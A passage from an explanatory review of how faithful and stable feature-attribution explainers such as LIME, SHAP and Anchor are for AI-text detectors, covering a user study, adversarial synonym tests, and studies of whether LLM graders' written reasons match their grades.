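Schoenegger and colleagues also tested whether explanations help people predict a detector's decisions. They recruited 36 people with a background in computer science, 27 of whom had never worked with explainers. Each participant saw one detector and one explainer. Participants first studied 18 documents with the detector's decisions and tried to predict its decisions on 18 others. They then saw the first 18 again, this time with explanations, and repeated their predictions.

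| Explainer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | p-value | "I understand why" | "I understand how" | "It will help me predict" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 74.1% | 64.4% | 0.006 | 3.60 | 3.37 | 3.31 |
| SHAP | 75.5% | 77.8% | 0.551 | 3.06 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
| Anchor | 69.4% | 69.9% | 1.000 | 2.57 | 2.48 | 2.51 |

The last three columns are average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. Participants found LIME the most useful, but their accuracy fell by 13% (9.7 percentage points) after they saw its explanations. SHAP and Anchor made no significant difference.

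LIME's low consistency may have contributed to this. Participants saw only one LIME explanation per document, so they couldn't notice that another run would have highlighted different words. They may have learned patterns from words that LIME picked largely by chance. LIME's short lists and familiar bar charts could also have made weak evidence look clear. The study can't separate these possible causes, and Schoenegger leaves the question to future work.

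The p-value for LIME is probably too small. The test treats 216 pairs of predictions as independent, but they came from only 12 people, a few of whom could account for much of the fall in accuracy. Also, no group repeated the task without explanations, so fatigue or second-guessing may have lowered everyone's accuracy, though that wouldn't explain why LIME did worse than the other two methods.

Even a clear improvement would not have shown that the explanations were faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when a model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when the highlighted words look sensible and would make better decisions, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

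### The dispute over similar inputs

Jacovi and Goldberg identified assumptions that researchers make, often without stating them, when they test faithfulness. One is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. If this is true, an explainer that gives very different explanations for two similar inputs with similar decisions is unfaithful. A continuity test can then disprove faithfulness with a single pair of documents, but can't prove it without checking an enormous number of pairs.

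Ju and colleagues reject the assumption for neural networks. They argue that an unchanged label is weak evidence about a model's reasoning, because with only two possible labels, even a model that reasoned at random would repeat its label half the time.

To test this without relying on an explainer, Ju and colleagues built a two-stage classifier. The first stage selects about 20% of the words in a film-review sentence, and the second receives only those words, so they are certain to be the only text used to choose the label. The researchers then searched for synonym replacements that changed the selection as much as possible but kept the label. When they replaced up to 10% of the words, 31.8% of the sentences had a version whose selection shared no words with the original selection, even though synonyms counted as the same word. With 20% replaced, 50.5% did.

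This is good evidence that a classifier can reach the same label from different words. It doesn't show how often this happens with ordinary edits, because the search was for the worst case. Each selection was also only four words from a twenty-word sentence, so it could change completely more easily than it could for a detector that reads a whole essay. The result is therefore a stronger objection to attacks on explanations than to the detector study's random edits.

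Ju and colleagues suggest testing explainers on models trained to resist misleading edits, and leaving out low-confidence predictions. Both steps would make it more likely that the model's reasoning stays the same. But anyone who has to explain an existing detector can't choose a more robust one, and its uncertain predictions most need explaining.

Stability can still be necessary for trust without being sufficient. Schoenegger and colleagues take this view, calling stability a prerequisite for users' trust. If the detector is deterministic, the case for consistency is stronger than the case for continuity, because an edit can justify a new explanation but nothing can justify one when the text is unchanged. A professor who sees the explanation change after a small edit has reason to investigate, but not yet to dismiss the explainer.

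Jacovi and Goldberg think it is unproductive to ask whether an explainer is faithful or not, because every explanation simplifies the model and will therefore fail on some input. They would rather measure how faithful an explainer is for a particular task or group of inputs. SHAP's results fit this approach, since its lead in the pointing game is about three times as large on the Guo detector as on DetectGPT.

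*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) defines another kind of stability that involves the model directly. An explanation is stable if the model's prediction from the highlighted words alone stays the same when a few more words are revealed. The first-word explainer can still pass this test. If a detector labels almost any heavily masked text "machine-generated", revealing two or three words besides the first will not change the label.

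Detectors that write out their reasons need a different test. Terentowicz, Lango and Dušek (2025), in *How (Un)faithful are Explainable LLM-based NLG Metrics?*, studied language models that list the errors in a text and then grade it. They changed the list and had the model grade the text again. In one test, they added an error that supposedly ruined the entire text, yet the grade stayed the same for more than 56% of the stories, so the listed errors often had little influence on it. A researcher could test a detector such as TELL the same way by changing its written reasons, provided it writes them before its verdict.

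In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that stability and faithfulness can conflict when a developer retrains a model. Suppose two features carry nearly the same information, as "in" and "conclusion" might if they usually appear together. One trained copy of the model may rely more on "in", and another, equally accurate copy may rely more on "conclusion". A faithful ranking has to put a different word first for each copy. A ranking that stays the same is wrong about one copy unless it ranks the two words as tied.

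Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP scores over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties. This would help a researcher who wants to know which words generally distinguish machine writing. It would help the professor less, because the verdict on her student came from one particular copy of the detector. The proof also concerns a feature's importance across a whole dataset, not its score in one document. It doesn't show that consistency and faithfulness conflict for a single fixed detector, where exact Shapley values would be the same in every run and would still depend entirely on the detector's outputs.
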